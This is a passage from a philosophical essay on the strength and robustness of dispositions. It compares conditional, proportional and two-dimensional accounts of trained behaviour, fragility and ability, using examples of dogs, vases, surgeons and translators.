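# Strength and Robustness of Dispositions, and What They Tell Us About Trained Behaviour

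## What a disposition is, and how strength differs from robustness

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass that sits in a cupboard for forty years without breaking is fragile the whole time. Solubility, a quick temper and a trained dog's readiness to sit on command are also dispositions. Philosophers have offered dispositional accounts of mental states, colours and values. Anyone who trains an animal or a machine is trying to produce a disposition in it.

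The strength of a disposition is how reliably it produces a behaviour in a stated set of circumstances, and its robustness is the range of circumstances over which the behaviour stays reliable enough. For example, one dog may sit nearly every time in the room where it learned the command but ignore the command in the park, while another obeys with mediocre reliability everywhere. The difference matters for trained behaviour because training usually takes place in a few settings and people want the result in many others, so a trainer can observe strength but has to guess at robustness. There is disagreement about whether the two belong on one scale, are separate dimensions, or are both partial summaries of something more detailed.

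For the glass, a blow is the *eliciting condition*, the event that triggers the disposition (philosophers mostly say "stimulus"), and breaking is the *manifestation*, the behaviour in which the disposition shows itself. For the dog, these are the command and the sitting. Everything else that varies when the eliciting condition occurs, such as the room, the speaker or a squirrel on the lawn, belongs to the *circumstances*. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn follows an earlier proposal by the philosopher Fisher and builds favourable circumstances into the description of the disposition. An interior designer who says that a television set is disposed to break if it falls, and a construction worker who denies it, can then both be right, because the designer has living rooms in mind and the construction worker has building sites in mind. The line between eliciting condition and circumstances is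 partly a choice. A whispered "sit" could count as a different command from a shouted one, or as the same command in different circumstances, as long as the same choice applies to both dogs in a comparison.

### The simple conditional analysis

The simple conditional analysis defines a disposition by what an object would do in given circumstances. An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck, which can be true even if nobody ever touches it. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Because the analysis says "if and only if", a single case in which the disposition is present and the conditional is false, or the reverse, is enough to refute it.

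An object can have a disposition even when the corresponding conditional is false. A glass in a well-padded parcel is still fragile, though it would not break if something struck the parcel. Philosophers call the padding a *mask* because it blocks the manifestation and leaves the disposition in place. In much the same way, a harness that holds a dog's hindquarters off the ground masks its disposition to sit when it hears "sit".

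A *fink* instead removes the disposition just as something tests it. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who introduced the idea, imagined a device attached to a live wire, meaning a wire disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The device detects the touch and makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but if a conductor did, no current would flow. The device can also run in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact. The conditional is then true of a wire that lacks the disposition, so the analysis fails in both directions.

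One objection to this counterexample is that if the device needs a moment to act, some current flows first and the conditional is true after all, while if it acts instantly, the case is too fantastic for anyone's intuitions about it to deserve much trust. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, avoided this objection by choosing a manifestation that takes time, namely a current large enough and long enough to electrocute someone. The device then only has to be quick, and an ordinary circuit-breaker would do, since it can cut the process off part-way.

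Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Choi and Gundersen, is to deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. On their view it has only the more specific disposition to break when struck without packing, and the conditional for that disposition is true. Lewis challenged this kind of reply by imagining a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, resolved to make it unbreakable the instant anything hits it. The glass is an exact duplicate of its unprotected neighbours, so it seems wrong to say that a bystander's intentions make it differ from them in fragility. The argument is persuasive for finks. For masks, however, Lewis was content to include the absence of packing in the eliciting condition, which the encyclopedia finds hard to reconcile with his own appeal to duplicates. Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that finks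 refute the conditional as an account of ordinary talk about dispositions, but not as an account of the philosophers' formula "disposed to M when C".

For dogs and glasses, ordinary talk about dispositions is what matters, and the simple analysis fails to capture it. Lewis kept the analysis as a rule of thumb because fragile things do, for the most part, break when struck. The qualification "for the most part" adds an allowance for exceptions that the simple analysis lacks.

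### Degrees

Dispositions come in degrees. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, and some people are more irascible than others. A single conditional can't capture these differences because it is either true or false. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, calls this a structural problem because it would remain even if there were no masks or finks. The same problem arises when the standard for a disposition shifts with context. What counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in a kitchen, and the natural explanation is that engineers and cooks put the cut-off at different points on a scale, which a single conditional does not provide. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raise the same objection and replace the single conditional with the proportion of cases in which the thing would show the manifestation.

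Dispositions can also vary by degree in probability. Some are themselves chancy, such as a fair coin's disposition to land heads. Masks can be chancy too. In Turyn's example, a sheet of bubble wrap lowers a glass's probability of breaking from 100% to 10%. The glass might still break on a given fall, even though the wrap was masking its fragility throughout. In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher Doris uses probabilities to describe character traits. An honest person may slip now and then without ceasing to be honest, so Doris rewrites the conditional so that someone with a trait will show the relevant behaviour in the relevant eliciting conditions with probability *p*, where *p* is markedly above chance.

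That is a clear improvement, but a single *p* doesn't capture how behaviour varies between situations. A friendly person might chat 90% of the time at a friend's dinner table and 30% of the time in a lift full of strangers. The simplest fix is to let the probability depend on the circumstances.

### The response curve

Write *c* for a set of circumstances. The *response curve* of a disposition is the function

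r(c) = p(manifestation | eliciting condition, c),

which gives, for each set of circumstances, the probability that the manifestation follows when the eliciting condition occurs. "Curve" is a loose word here, since circumstances seldom lie along a line. For a dog that hears "sit" in ten places, the curve is a list of ten numbers, and one could estimate each by giving the command many times in the same place.

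Strength is the value of this function at one point. Choose reference circumstances c₀, for trained behaviour usually those of training, and the strength is r(c₀). Robustness concerns the whole list. Choose a level *t* that the probability has to exceed, and the robustness at that level is

R(t) = the share of circumstances in which r(c) > t.

Calculating a share of circumstances requires deciding which ones to count and how much weight to give each. One might weight them by how often they arise or by how serious a failure in them would be.

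Consider two dogs and ten equally common settings. Dog A sits on command 98% of the time in five settings, including the training room, and 10% of the time in the other five. Dog B sits on command 54% of the time in each of the ten. Both dogs average 54%, because (5 × 98 + 5 × 10) / 10 = 54.

In the training room A's disposition is much the stronger, at 98% against 54%. Which dog has the more robust one depends on the level:

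| Required level | Settings where A exceeds it | Settings where B exceeds it | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | equal |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | B |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A |

B is more robust at levels between 10% and 54%, and A is more robust between 54% and 98%. Neither ranking is more correct, because the level that matters depends on the purpose. For a trick that amuses visitors, 50% may be enough. An owner who needs the dog to sit at the kerb wants at least 90%, which B does not reach anywhere.

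The reversal follows from the equal averages, because robustness summed over all levels from 0 to 1 equals the average probability. For A, the probability exceeds any level below 10% in all ten settings and levels between 10% and 98% in half of them, so the sum is 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.54. For B, it is 1 × 0.54 = 0.54. If two dogs have the same sum but not the same robustness at every level, each must be more robust than the other at some level. A comparison that calls one dog "more robust" is therefore incomplete without a stated level, even when everyone agrees on the settings.

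Strength also depends on which setting is the reference. If it is one of A's five bad settings, B is the stronger dog, by 54% to 10%.

### Other things people call strong

Researchers in behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences shape what animals and people do, have long used "response strength" in several senses. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (de Haan and Simon, 2024) lists probability, speed of response, force and resistance to extinction among them. B. F. Skinner wanted the science to study probability of response. Strength as a value of the response curve is closest to that sense and should be kept separate from the others.

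A low trigger threshold is different from strength. Vetter describes a vase, Ming, that breaks under a blow of 5 newtons or more, and a more delicate one, Meissen, that needs only 1 newton. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) Most people would call Meissen more fragile, and in one good sense it is. But both vases always break under a blow of 8 newtons, so their dispositions are equally strong for that eliciting condition. Likewise, a dog that responds to a whisper need not be more reliable, once it has heard the command, than one that needs a shout. Someone could legitimately count force among the circumstances instead, which would make Meissen's low threshold a form of robustness across blows, but they would then be measuring something different.

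Intensity, the degree of a response when it occurs, is a separate property. Turyn points out that bubble wrap may keep a glass from shattering but still let it crack a little. Two dogs may obey equally often even though one drops to the floor at once and the other lowers itself slowly. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* defines "dispositional strength" as the sum of a thing's response intensities across situations, each weighted by its relevance. In the paper's three experiments, on vulnerability, fragility, flammability and solubility, people judged a disposition stronger when it would show itself in actual situations rather than merely possible ones, and also when the stakes were high. Everyday judgments of strength thus seem to mix intensity with range and importance, which is a reason to define "strength" before measuring anything.

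A disposition's *persistence* is how well it survives later changes to its bearer. Dispositions come and go, as Lewis remarks, and people can cause this. For example, glass-blowers heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile. A dog might sit on command everywhere in June but no longer do so by September because it stopped getting treats. Its disposition was strong and robust in June but not very persistent.

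According to behavioural momentum theory, strength and persistence can move in opposite directions. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the theory, the rate of a response depends on how the reward is tied to the response, while its resistance to change depends on the total rate of reward in that context. Extra rewards that the animal gets without performing the behaviour should therefore make the behaviour less frequent but harder to disrupt. Clinicians have documented this pattern when they reward an alternative to a behaviour they want to reduce.

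"Resistance to change" is not quite the same as persistence. In the human experiments of *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, participants worked for rewards with a computer mouse, then had to use a spring-loaded button that took more effort. Their responding generally declined less where rewards had been more frequent, while the size of the rewards made no systematic difference. But the stiffer button changed the circumstances, and the person pressing it may have had the same response curve as before, so the result bears on robustness at least as much as on persistence. Withdrawing the reward altogether is a better test of persistence because it gives the person something new to learn.

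### The same distinction under other names

There is no standard vocabulary for these distinctions, but the nearest match to strength and robustness is a pair of terms in Doris. A trait has *stability* if it shows itself reliably over repeated trials of similar eliciting conditions, and *consistency* if it does so across diverse conditions, including some that discourage the behaviour. Doris notes that stability does not entail consistency. The terms do not match strength and robustness exactly. Stability involves some persistence, because repeated trials take time, and what Doris calls a "robust trait" must be both reliable and wide-ranging. Doris also does not set one level of reliability for every trait, since people may expect loyalty to be unfailing but hold compassion to a lower standard.

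Philosophers who write about abilities use different terms. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, uses "fallibility" for how liable an ability is to fail on a particular occasion, which Mele and Jaster discuss as "reliability". This is close to strength, except that it applies to things an agent does by trying. Schwarz, in *Ability, control, and chance*, uses "robustness" for success under a variety of circumstances and contrasts it with "control", the power to guarantee a result without relying on favourable conditions. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, counts both local control and the availability of an act across many circumstances as kinds of robustness. A learner driver who can park securely in one quiet street, and nowhere else, has the first kind.

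## The view that a disposition has one degree

People call one glass more fragile than another as if fragility were a single quantity, like weight. The theory closest to this way of talking puts each disposition on a single scale, where a thing has more of the disposition if it would show the manifestation in more of the relevant cases. On this theory, a dog that learns to sit more reliably in the kitchen and a dog that learns to sit in the park as well have made the same kind of progress, because both now sit in more cases than before, and strength and robustness count towards one total.

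### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman proposed the best-known version of this theory in a short paper of 2007 and developed it a year later in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. Their analysis is:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is one fully specific way for the eliciting condition to occur. If the condition is that someone drops the glass, a C-case specifies the height, the hardness of the floor, the density of the air and anything else that affects whether the glass breaks. There are many ways to drop a glass, so there are many C-cases, each with its own precise conditional. The laws of nature and the glass's intrinsic properties (what it is like apart from its surroundings) stay the same in every C-case.

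A single conditional can misclassify an object even if it is precise enough to exclude padding and other interference. Manley and Wasserman call the strategy of using such a conditional "getting specific", and their objection to it is the *Achilles' heel*. Imagine a concrete block that survives almost anything, but breaks in a chain reaction if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nothing interferes with the block during that fall, and the chosen conditional could describe that very fall. The block would then count as fragile, which it plainly is not. Conversely, a crystal glass might survive one particular kind of fall and shatter in all the others. Counting C-cases gives the right answer for both, since the block breaks in one out of a great many and the glass breaks in all but one.

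Masks stop being a problem for much the same reason. Padding affects which case the glass is in, but not how many of the C-cases end in breakage. The C-cases include falls in padded parcels, which the glass survives, but they include many more falls without padding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the analysis also handles mimics, which show the manifestation without having the disposition. Lewis's example is a foam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A person nearby hates foam and tears the dish apart on hearing the sound. The dish would break if struck near that person, but it would survive most blows in most places, so it is not fragile.

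The proportional analysis also explains comparisons. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more C-cases. Context then only has to set a cut-off, which need not be high. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Some dispositions have no particular eliciting condition. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so a conditional would have nothing specific in its "if" clause. On this analysis, the C-cases are situations of any kind, and the person is talkative if he would talk in enough of them.

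A single scale is also useful. As Manley and Wasserman say, people who learn that a thing is fragile handle it with care because they know that many kinds of rough treatment would break it, even if they don't know which kinds.

### Dispositions that might not show themselves

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not show it when triggered. Such dispositions are a problem for any analysis that relies on "would". On the standard account of conditionals, the claim that a glass would break if dropped is true only if the glass breaks in *all* the closest possible situations in which someone drops it, so the claim is false if the glass might survive. Hájek thinks the classic fink cases are somewhat contrived, but minkish dispositions are easy to find among animals. Trained behaviour is nearly always minkish, since even a very well-trained dog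 might ignore a command.

Counting conditionals does not solve this problem by itself. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* describes an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in each C-case. An ordinary plate may be like this, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics there is always a tiny chance that its particles fly off sideways when someone drops it. The object is obviously fragile. But it might survive in every C-case, so none of the precise conditionals is true of it, and the proportion of C-cases in which it "would" break is zero. An ordinary Achilles' heel affects only one case, so the proportion can stay high, whereas here there is a chance of survival in every case.

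Manley and Wasserman respond by replacing "would" with "would probably". The analysis then needs two cut-offs, one for how probable the breaking has to be within a case and another for how many cases have to reach that probability. Vetter prefers to treat each case as a complete possible history, including how every chance event turns out. The object then either breaks in a given case or does not, so one cut-off is enough. She considers this account simpler and argues that anyone who wants the second cut-off has to show that it explains something.

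The choice between Manley and Wasserman's remedy and Vetter's is a choice between two dimensions and one. Manley and Wasserman's has the same form as the definition of robustness at a stated level. Vetter's amounts to an average because, if histories count in proportion to their chances, the share of cases in which a dog sits is its response curve averaged over all circumstances. The two dogs with equal averages therefore tie on Vetter's count, while with two cut-offs, which dog ranks higher depends on the required level.

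The average has the advantage of distinguishing between probabilities that a cut-off treats alike because they all lie above it. Manley and Wasserman themselves note that "would probably" is not enough to explain degrees, because a very high chance of breaking ought to count for more than a moderately high one.

### Dropping the eliciting condition

Manley and Wasserman turn to many conditionals because a single one has no degrees. Vetter reaches the same conclusion by an argument that does not depend on degrees. If one conditional captured fragility, it would have to be true of every fragile thing, interference aside, and every breaking that shows fragility would have to be an instance of it.

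The conditional "it would break if someone hit it with a hammer" may well be true of every fragile thing. But a glass that shatters when a soprano sings also shows its fragility, even though nobody hit it. One could widen the condition to "if stressed", where stress includes hammer blows, singing, changes of temperature and whatever else breaks fragile things. The wider conditional is too easy to refute, because carrying a fragile vase into a colder room stresses it without breaking it.

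No single conditional captures fragility, even if we consider only blows. In a context where the sturdiest things that count as fragile need a blow of 10 newtons to break them and the most delicate need 0.1, Ming, the vase that breaks at 5 newtons or more, counts as fragile. But Ming survives a blow of 2 newtons, so it is false that it would break under any blow of at least 0.1. If the threshold is 10 instead, the conditional is true of Ming, but Ming's breaking under a blow of 8 newtons no longer counts as showing its fragility. A threshold of 5 suits only Ming. It doesn't count the more delicate Meissen's breaking under a blow of 2 as showing fragility, and it makes the conditional false of a slightly sturdier vase that people would still call fragile. A single conditional fits only a disposition as specific as breaking under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, which nobody has a use for. Fragility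 therefore corresponds to infinitely many conditionals, as does almost any disposition whose eliciting condition comes in degrees.

Vetter takes this as a reason to stop defining dispositions by conditionals. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, she proposes that a disposition has a manifestation but no eliciting condition. On this view, fragility is the disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can easily break. Dictionaries define "fragile" in roughly the same way.

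Vetter measures how easily a thing breaks by the proportion of cases in which it breaks, where a case consists of a possible world, a time and an object. The object's intrinsic make-up stays the same across cases, while its surroundings vary as much as possible. One thing is more fragile than another if it breaks in a larger proportion of cases. "Easily" can't just mean that the thing breaks in some possible situation close to a normal one, because the one fall that breaks the concrete block could be as normal as any other. Fragility requires only a small proportion, because even a champagne glass sits safely on a shelf in most cases.

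This removes a problem with the phrase "suitable proportion". Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but the violent man needs to be violent on only a third of evenings to count as violent. If the suitable proportion can be almost anything, the analysis isn't very informative until someone explains what the proportion has to be suitable for. Without eliciting conditions, the required proportion is always very low. A thing is breakable if it breaks in one case and fragile if it breaks in a few, and Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in perhaps fewer than 1% of all cases.

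This threshold may be too low for some dispositions. Manley and Wasserman object that an atom does not count as disposed to remain stable merely because it would do so in a more than negligible share of situations. Vetter replies that stability is only the absence of a disposition to change, much as sturdiness is the absence of fragility. Obedience looks like a harder example for Vetter, since we don't call a dog obedient for sitting on command a few times. Perhaps Vetter could treat obedience as the absence of a disposition to disobey.

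Trained behaviour raises another difficulty, because a lazy dog that sits all day would sit in more cases than a well-trained one, without obeying anybody. Vetter discusses a similar pair, claustrophobia and the fear of heights, which are different dispositions even though both show themselves in anxiety. She includes the cause in the manifestation, so that claustrophobia is a disposition to feel anxiety *because of* an enclosed space. The trained dog's disposition would then be to sit because someone told it to. This solves the problem but makes Vetter's view hard to tell apart from Manley and Wasserman's in practice. If the cases contain equally many commands for each dog, the dog that obeys the largest share of its commands also sits because of a command in the largest share of cases.

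### Abilities as success rates

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, gives a similar account of abilities. On her "success view", someone has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a track record, which covers only actual attempts. A track record is evidence about the rate, but it can mislead, as when a poor archer gets lucky. For abilities that don't depend on an intention, such as hearing, a trigger such as a sound takes the place of the intention. Jaster suggests that dispositions in general work like this.

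Her account of degrees has two components. *Reliability* is the range of circumstances in which the agent succeeds, and *achievement* is how well she performs. Jaster combines them in what she calls a toy model:

success rate = (m × reliability) + (n × achievement),

where m and n are weights that depend on the context. Archers mostly need reliability, so n is zero. Someone judging pianists may care only about the quality of the playing and set m to zero.

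Of these two components, reliability covers both strength and robustness, while achievement is closer to intensity, the degree of a response when it occurs. Jaster borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan of a driver who learns to drive safely even on ice, which is a gain in robustness. Jaster adds that an agent also becomes more reliable by succeeding more often in the same kind of circumstances, which is a gain in strength. For Jaster, both gains improve one quantity, though Kikkert objects to using success rates as a measure of ability.

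Jaster does offer a way to change the set of cases. She would say that someone who has practised handstands for years and now has a broken arm has the *general* ability to do a handstand but lacks the *specific* ability to do one here and now. The definition is the same for both abilities, but the relevant situations differ. For the general ability, they share his strength and sense of balance, while the state of his arm varies. For the specific ability, his arm is broken in all of them. There are many grades in between, depending on how many facts stay fixed. When every fact stays fixed, only the actual situation is left and, if the world is deterministic, success is all or nothing.

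### Measuring infinitely many cases

A proportion is easy to calculate for ten settings but not for all possible circumstances, because there are infinitely many. Jaster's example is her own ability to jump. Her muscles stay the same across the relevant situations, but the length of each hair on her head can vary continuously, so she intends to jump in infinitely many situations and succeeds in infinitely many. Dividing one infinite number by another gives no useful answer. Comparing infinite sets by how many members they have does not help either, since many sets that look very different in size have the same number of members.

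Manley and Wasserman point out that there is sometimes a natural substitute for counting. A line contains as many points between 1 and 2 metres as between 2 and 100 metres, but the second stretch is longer, and a point chosen at random is far more likely to lie in it. The analysis needs what mathematicians call a *measure*, which would assign sizes to sets of cases as length does to sets of points. Manley and Wasserman mention objective probability and a standard measure from physics on the possible states of a system, but they are not confident that either will work.

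Jaster is more optimistic. She argues that every current account of abilities relies on proportions of situations in some form, so the problem is not a special objection to hers. She cites the philosopher John Bigelow's proposal to define distances between possible worlds by how similar they are, which would let us compare the sizes of regions of worlds. She admits that finding the right similarity measure is difficult, and says she would use probabilities instead if the project failed.

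Vetter avoids the mathematics by replacing the infinite set with a finite one that contains as much variety as possible. Several finite sets might do equally well. She accepts this as long as they agree on the clear cases, since words like "fragile" are vague.

All of these replies face the problem that different measures can give different answers, even for a simple example. Suppose that a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than 1 metre, and consider falls of up to 4 metres. If equal ranges of height count equally, the glass breaks in 75% of cases. But landing speed grows with the square root of the height (ignoring air resistance), so a fall from 1 metre ends at half the speed of a fall from 4 metres. If equal ranges of landing speed count equally, the glass breaks in only 50% of the same falls. Neither measure is more natural than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the worry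 that people who understand the word "fragile" would somehow need access to the right measure.

Comparisons between objects are often more reliable than the proportions themselves. Every blow that breaks Ming also breaks Meissen, and some blows break only Meissen, so Meissen is more fragile on any measure that gives those extra blows some weight. A single scale may seem so natural for glasses and vases because the circumstances that break the sturdier one usually break the other too. Trained behaviour often lacks this pattern. Each of the two dogs does better than the other in five of the ten settings, so their ranking depends on how much each setting counts.

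### Equal totals from different patterns

Vetter noticed that two things can show a disposition in the same proportion of cases and still seem to differ in that disposition. In her example, Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her and never otherwise. Betty sometimes loses hers when someone shouts, stares, politely asks her to wait or fails to bring the dessert she wanted. The two might get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, but Vetter thinks people would still call Betty more irascible, because the situations that anger her are harder to avoid.

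This is one reason Vetter wants her finite set to be as varied as possible. Suppose that 40 cases out of 100 involve shouting and the other 60 are divided equally among six other kinds of provocation. If Ann loses her temper in every shouting case and no others, and Betty loses hers in 40% of cases of each kind, both women get angry in 40 cases. In a more varied set, where each of the seven kinds counts equally, Ann's share falls to one in seven, about 14%, while Betty's is still 40%.

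The correction works for Ann and Betty because one kind of situation had too much weight. It doesn't help with the two dogs, because their ten settings already count equally. Even if the settings are as different from one another as possible, both dogs still score 54%.

A defender of the single scale can reply that the question of which dog is more disposed to sit is incomplete until someone specifies the cases. Dog A is more disposed to sit among commands in the training room, by 98% to 54%, and dog B is among commands in A's five bad settings, by 54% to 10%. Jaster moves from general to specific abilities in the same way. The reply fully accounts for strength, because strength is the proportion of successes in the reference circumstances. It is also not unreasonable to require that the cases be specified, since comparisons of robustness need a stated level too.

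Another reply is to let context set the weights. Suppose one of the ten settings is the kerb of a busy road, and the owner gives it half the total weight and divides the rest equally among the other nine. A's score rises to about 74% if the kerb is one of its good settings and falls to about 34% if it is one of its bad ones. B scores 54% with these or any other weights, because it obeys equally often in every setting. This breaks the tie in a way that suits the owner. But the weights reflect what the owner cares about, so another owner could rank the same dogs the other way round without being wrong about either dog.

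Neither reply recovers robustness at a stated level. Finding it requires checking each setting separately and then counting those that pass. That procedure has the two cut-offs that Vetter wanted to avoid, but here the extra one explains why B is no use to an owner who needs 90%.

The loss also matters for judging training. Suppose A's owner trains it in one of its five bad settings until it obeys 98% of the time there. A's average rises from 54% to 62.8%. B's owner could get the same rise by making B 8.8 percentage points more reliable in all ten settings. On a single scale with equal weights, the two dogs have improved equally, but A's owner can now safely rely on A in a sixth setting, while B's owner still can't safely rely on B in any.

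## The view that reliability and range are separate dimensions

Making dog A reliable in a sixth setting can raise a single score by the same amount as making dog B slightly more reliable in all ten. One explanation is that the score combines how secure success is on a given occasion with the number of occasions on which success is possible at all, and that these two quantities vary independently. Kikkert defends a detailed version of this view for abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* defines as powers that relate an agent to an action. A trained dog's readiness to sit is not quite an ability, since a dog may be able to sit and still ignore the command, but much of her argument applies to it too.

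### Two surgeons and two meanings of "general"

Kikkert starts with two surgeons who perform the same operation. Surgeon A succeeds more often across patients in general, and surgeon B more often with one type of patient. Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time with every type of patient, while B succeeds 97% of the time with patients of type T and 70% with the rest. Each surgeon is more able in one sense, and a patient of type T should choose B.

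Kikkert points out that this is not yet an argument for two dimensions. Both comparisons use a success rate, and only the set of patients differs. She needs a kind of robustness that isn't a success rate. Before looking for one, she separates two meanings of "general ability" that are easy to confuse.

Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, distinguishes two senses in which an ability can be general. In the first, someone has the ability even without an opportunity to use it. For example, a trained tennis player can serve in this sense even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. In the second, the ability extends to a wide range of circumstances. Kittle uses "general" only for the first sense and calls the second "generic".

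His main example is four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it with any music. In a silent room none of them has the opportunity, yet all four still have their abilities, and Margot's still has a wider range than Marvin's. So the difference in range can't be a difference in opportunity. Kittle concludes that a complete description of an ability must include the circumstances in which to assess it. An opportunity is then any actual situation that fits the description.

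Only the second meaning is relevant to robustness. Whether music is currently playing determines whether Margot can use her ability, but not how wide the ability's range is.

A very narrow ability can still be useful. Kittle describes Dan, a nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. If a friend needs to move some boxes along such a road on a quiet Sunday, Dan can help, whereas someone who has never had a lesson cannot. Kittle accepts that, on this view, people also have some odd abilities, such as the ability to beat a tennis champion who is ill, hobbled and under anaesthetic.

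He also notes that anyone with a wide-ranging ability must have some narrower one, because we can always pick out the circumstances where they succeed. The reverse is not true, since Dan may fail on every other kind of road. We can therefore raise almost any success rate by describing the circumstances more narrowly. Surgeon B's 97% means little to a patient who doesn't know that it covers only type T.

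### Small risks that add up

Kikkert asks what it takes to *exercise* an ability, as opposed to having one, and finds a kind of robustness that isn't a success rate. A novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded while standing on one leg has done it only by luck. Kikkert argues that it is not enough to require that the person would also have succeeded in a high proportion of similar situations, though this is a natural way to rule out luck.

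Her argument comes from the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers think a person knows something only if their belief is *safe*, meaning they could not easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at noon, and happens to look at noon, has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a few minutes earlier.

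Williamson argues that a safe belief has to be true in all the closest situations in which the person holds it. If a small risk of error were acceptable, a set of safe beliefs could entail an unsafe one. For example, an acrobat on a tightrope may believe of each point along the rope that she won't fall there, and each belief may carry only a tiny risk of error. The risk that she falls somewhere may still be large, so the belief that she won't fall at all, which follows from the others, would not be safe.

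Kikkert makes the same argument about a translator who translates a text sentence by sentence. Suppose that the translator gets each sentence right 99% of the time and that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one sentence makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance of a faultless text of 100 sentences is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Greater accuracy postpones the problem but does not remove it:

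| Length of text | Chance of no errors at 99% per sentence | Chance of no errors at 99.9% per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 90% | 99% |
| 100 sentences | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 sentences | 0.004% | 37% |

The argument assumes that the translator's mistakes are roughly independent of each other. If the translator makes mistakes only on bad days and then gets every sentence wrong, the chance of a faultless text stays at 99% however long the text is. But mistakes that occur more or less at random are common enough for the argument to hold.

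Suppose the translator gets all 100 sentences right. If a 99% success rate is enough to count as exercising an ability, she exercised her ability with every sentence. But she was more likely than not to make at least one mistake in the text, so by the same standard she did not exercise an ability to translate the text. Kikkert finds this unacceptable, because translating the text consists in translating its sentences.

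Her solution is to require success in all the very nearest scenarios. If no sentence contains an error in any of those scenarios, then neither does the whole text, so the risk of error doesn't accumulate from sentence to sentence. She limits the requirement to the very nearest scenarios because she thinks requiring success in every *nearby* one would be too demanding.

### Control and availability

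Kikkert calls this first kind of robustness *local control*. An agent has more of it the further away the nearest scenario in which they fail is. The second kind, *global availability*, is greater when the act is open to the agent across a wider range of circumstances. Roughly, an act is open to someone if they end up doing it or could choose to do it.

Combining the two gives four kinds of claim about what someone can do:

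| | Without local control | With local control |
|---|---|---|
| On this occasion | The act is open to the agent | The agent can exercise the ability |
| Across many circumstances | The act is generally open to the agent | The agent can generally exercise the ability |

Someone who rolls a six with a fair die fits only the top left description. It was possible for them to roll a six, since they did, but it was pure luck. A learner driver who parks securely in one quiet street fits the top right. The learner would still succeed if the position of the car or the length of the gap were slightly different, but could not park on a hill or in heavy traffic.

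Rolling a number *lower* than six belongs in the bottom left. The chance is five in six, about 83%, on any table and in any weather, so the act is widely available, but the roller never controls the result. An experienced driver who can park securely almost anywhere fits all four descriptions.

These examples also show that the two dimensions are not completely independent. Local control brings at least a little availability, because even the nearest scenarios involve slightly different circumstances. But even wide availability does not bring any control.

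### Where control differs from strength

Local control and global availability do not correspond exactly to strength and robustness. Global availability is fairly close to robustness, but it does not require the act to reach any set level of reliability in each circumstance. Robustness at a level near 100% is closer to the bottom right of the table, where the agent has control in many circumstances.

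Local control differs more from strength, which is a probability in fixed circumstances. Kikkert calls control a kind of local necessity. The circumstances can vary a little, but control requires that there be no failures among the nearest variations.

As a result, two agents can be equal in strength and differ in control. For example, one driver might be able to park in any gap of at least 6 metres, and another in any gap of at least 4.8 metres. Both succeed every time in a 7-metre gap, so each has a strength of 100%. But the second driver has more control, because they would still succeed if the gap were 2 metres shorter, while the first would fail.

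High strength doesn't guarantee control either. Dog A ignores 2% of commands in the training room, so its strength there is 98%, whatever causes the lapses. If it ignores commands only when a squirrel passes the window, then when no squirrel is about, it may sit in all the very nearest scenarios. If its attention lapses at random, a lapse could just as easily have happened this time, so it has no control in Kikkert's sense.

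Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, accepts this gap between closeness and frequency. He describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning it depends on which possibilities are close, not on how probable they are. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, gives the example of believing that a lottery ticket will lose. The belief is extremely likely to be true, yet it is risky in the modal sense because the ticket could easily win. Adding a million tickets to the lottery makes the belief more probable but no safer. Grossi thinks that both notions of risk are legitimate and that many disagreements come from confusing them.

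It is hard to say which scenarios are nearest. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology* reports the philosopher's complaint that people who agree about safety often mean different things by "close", including similarity, chance and normality. Kikkert uses what is normal for the task. Until this is settled, we can still say that the second driver has more control than the first, because gaps can be ranked by length. It is much harder to compare a dog's control over sitting with its control over fetching.

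### How fragile a success is

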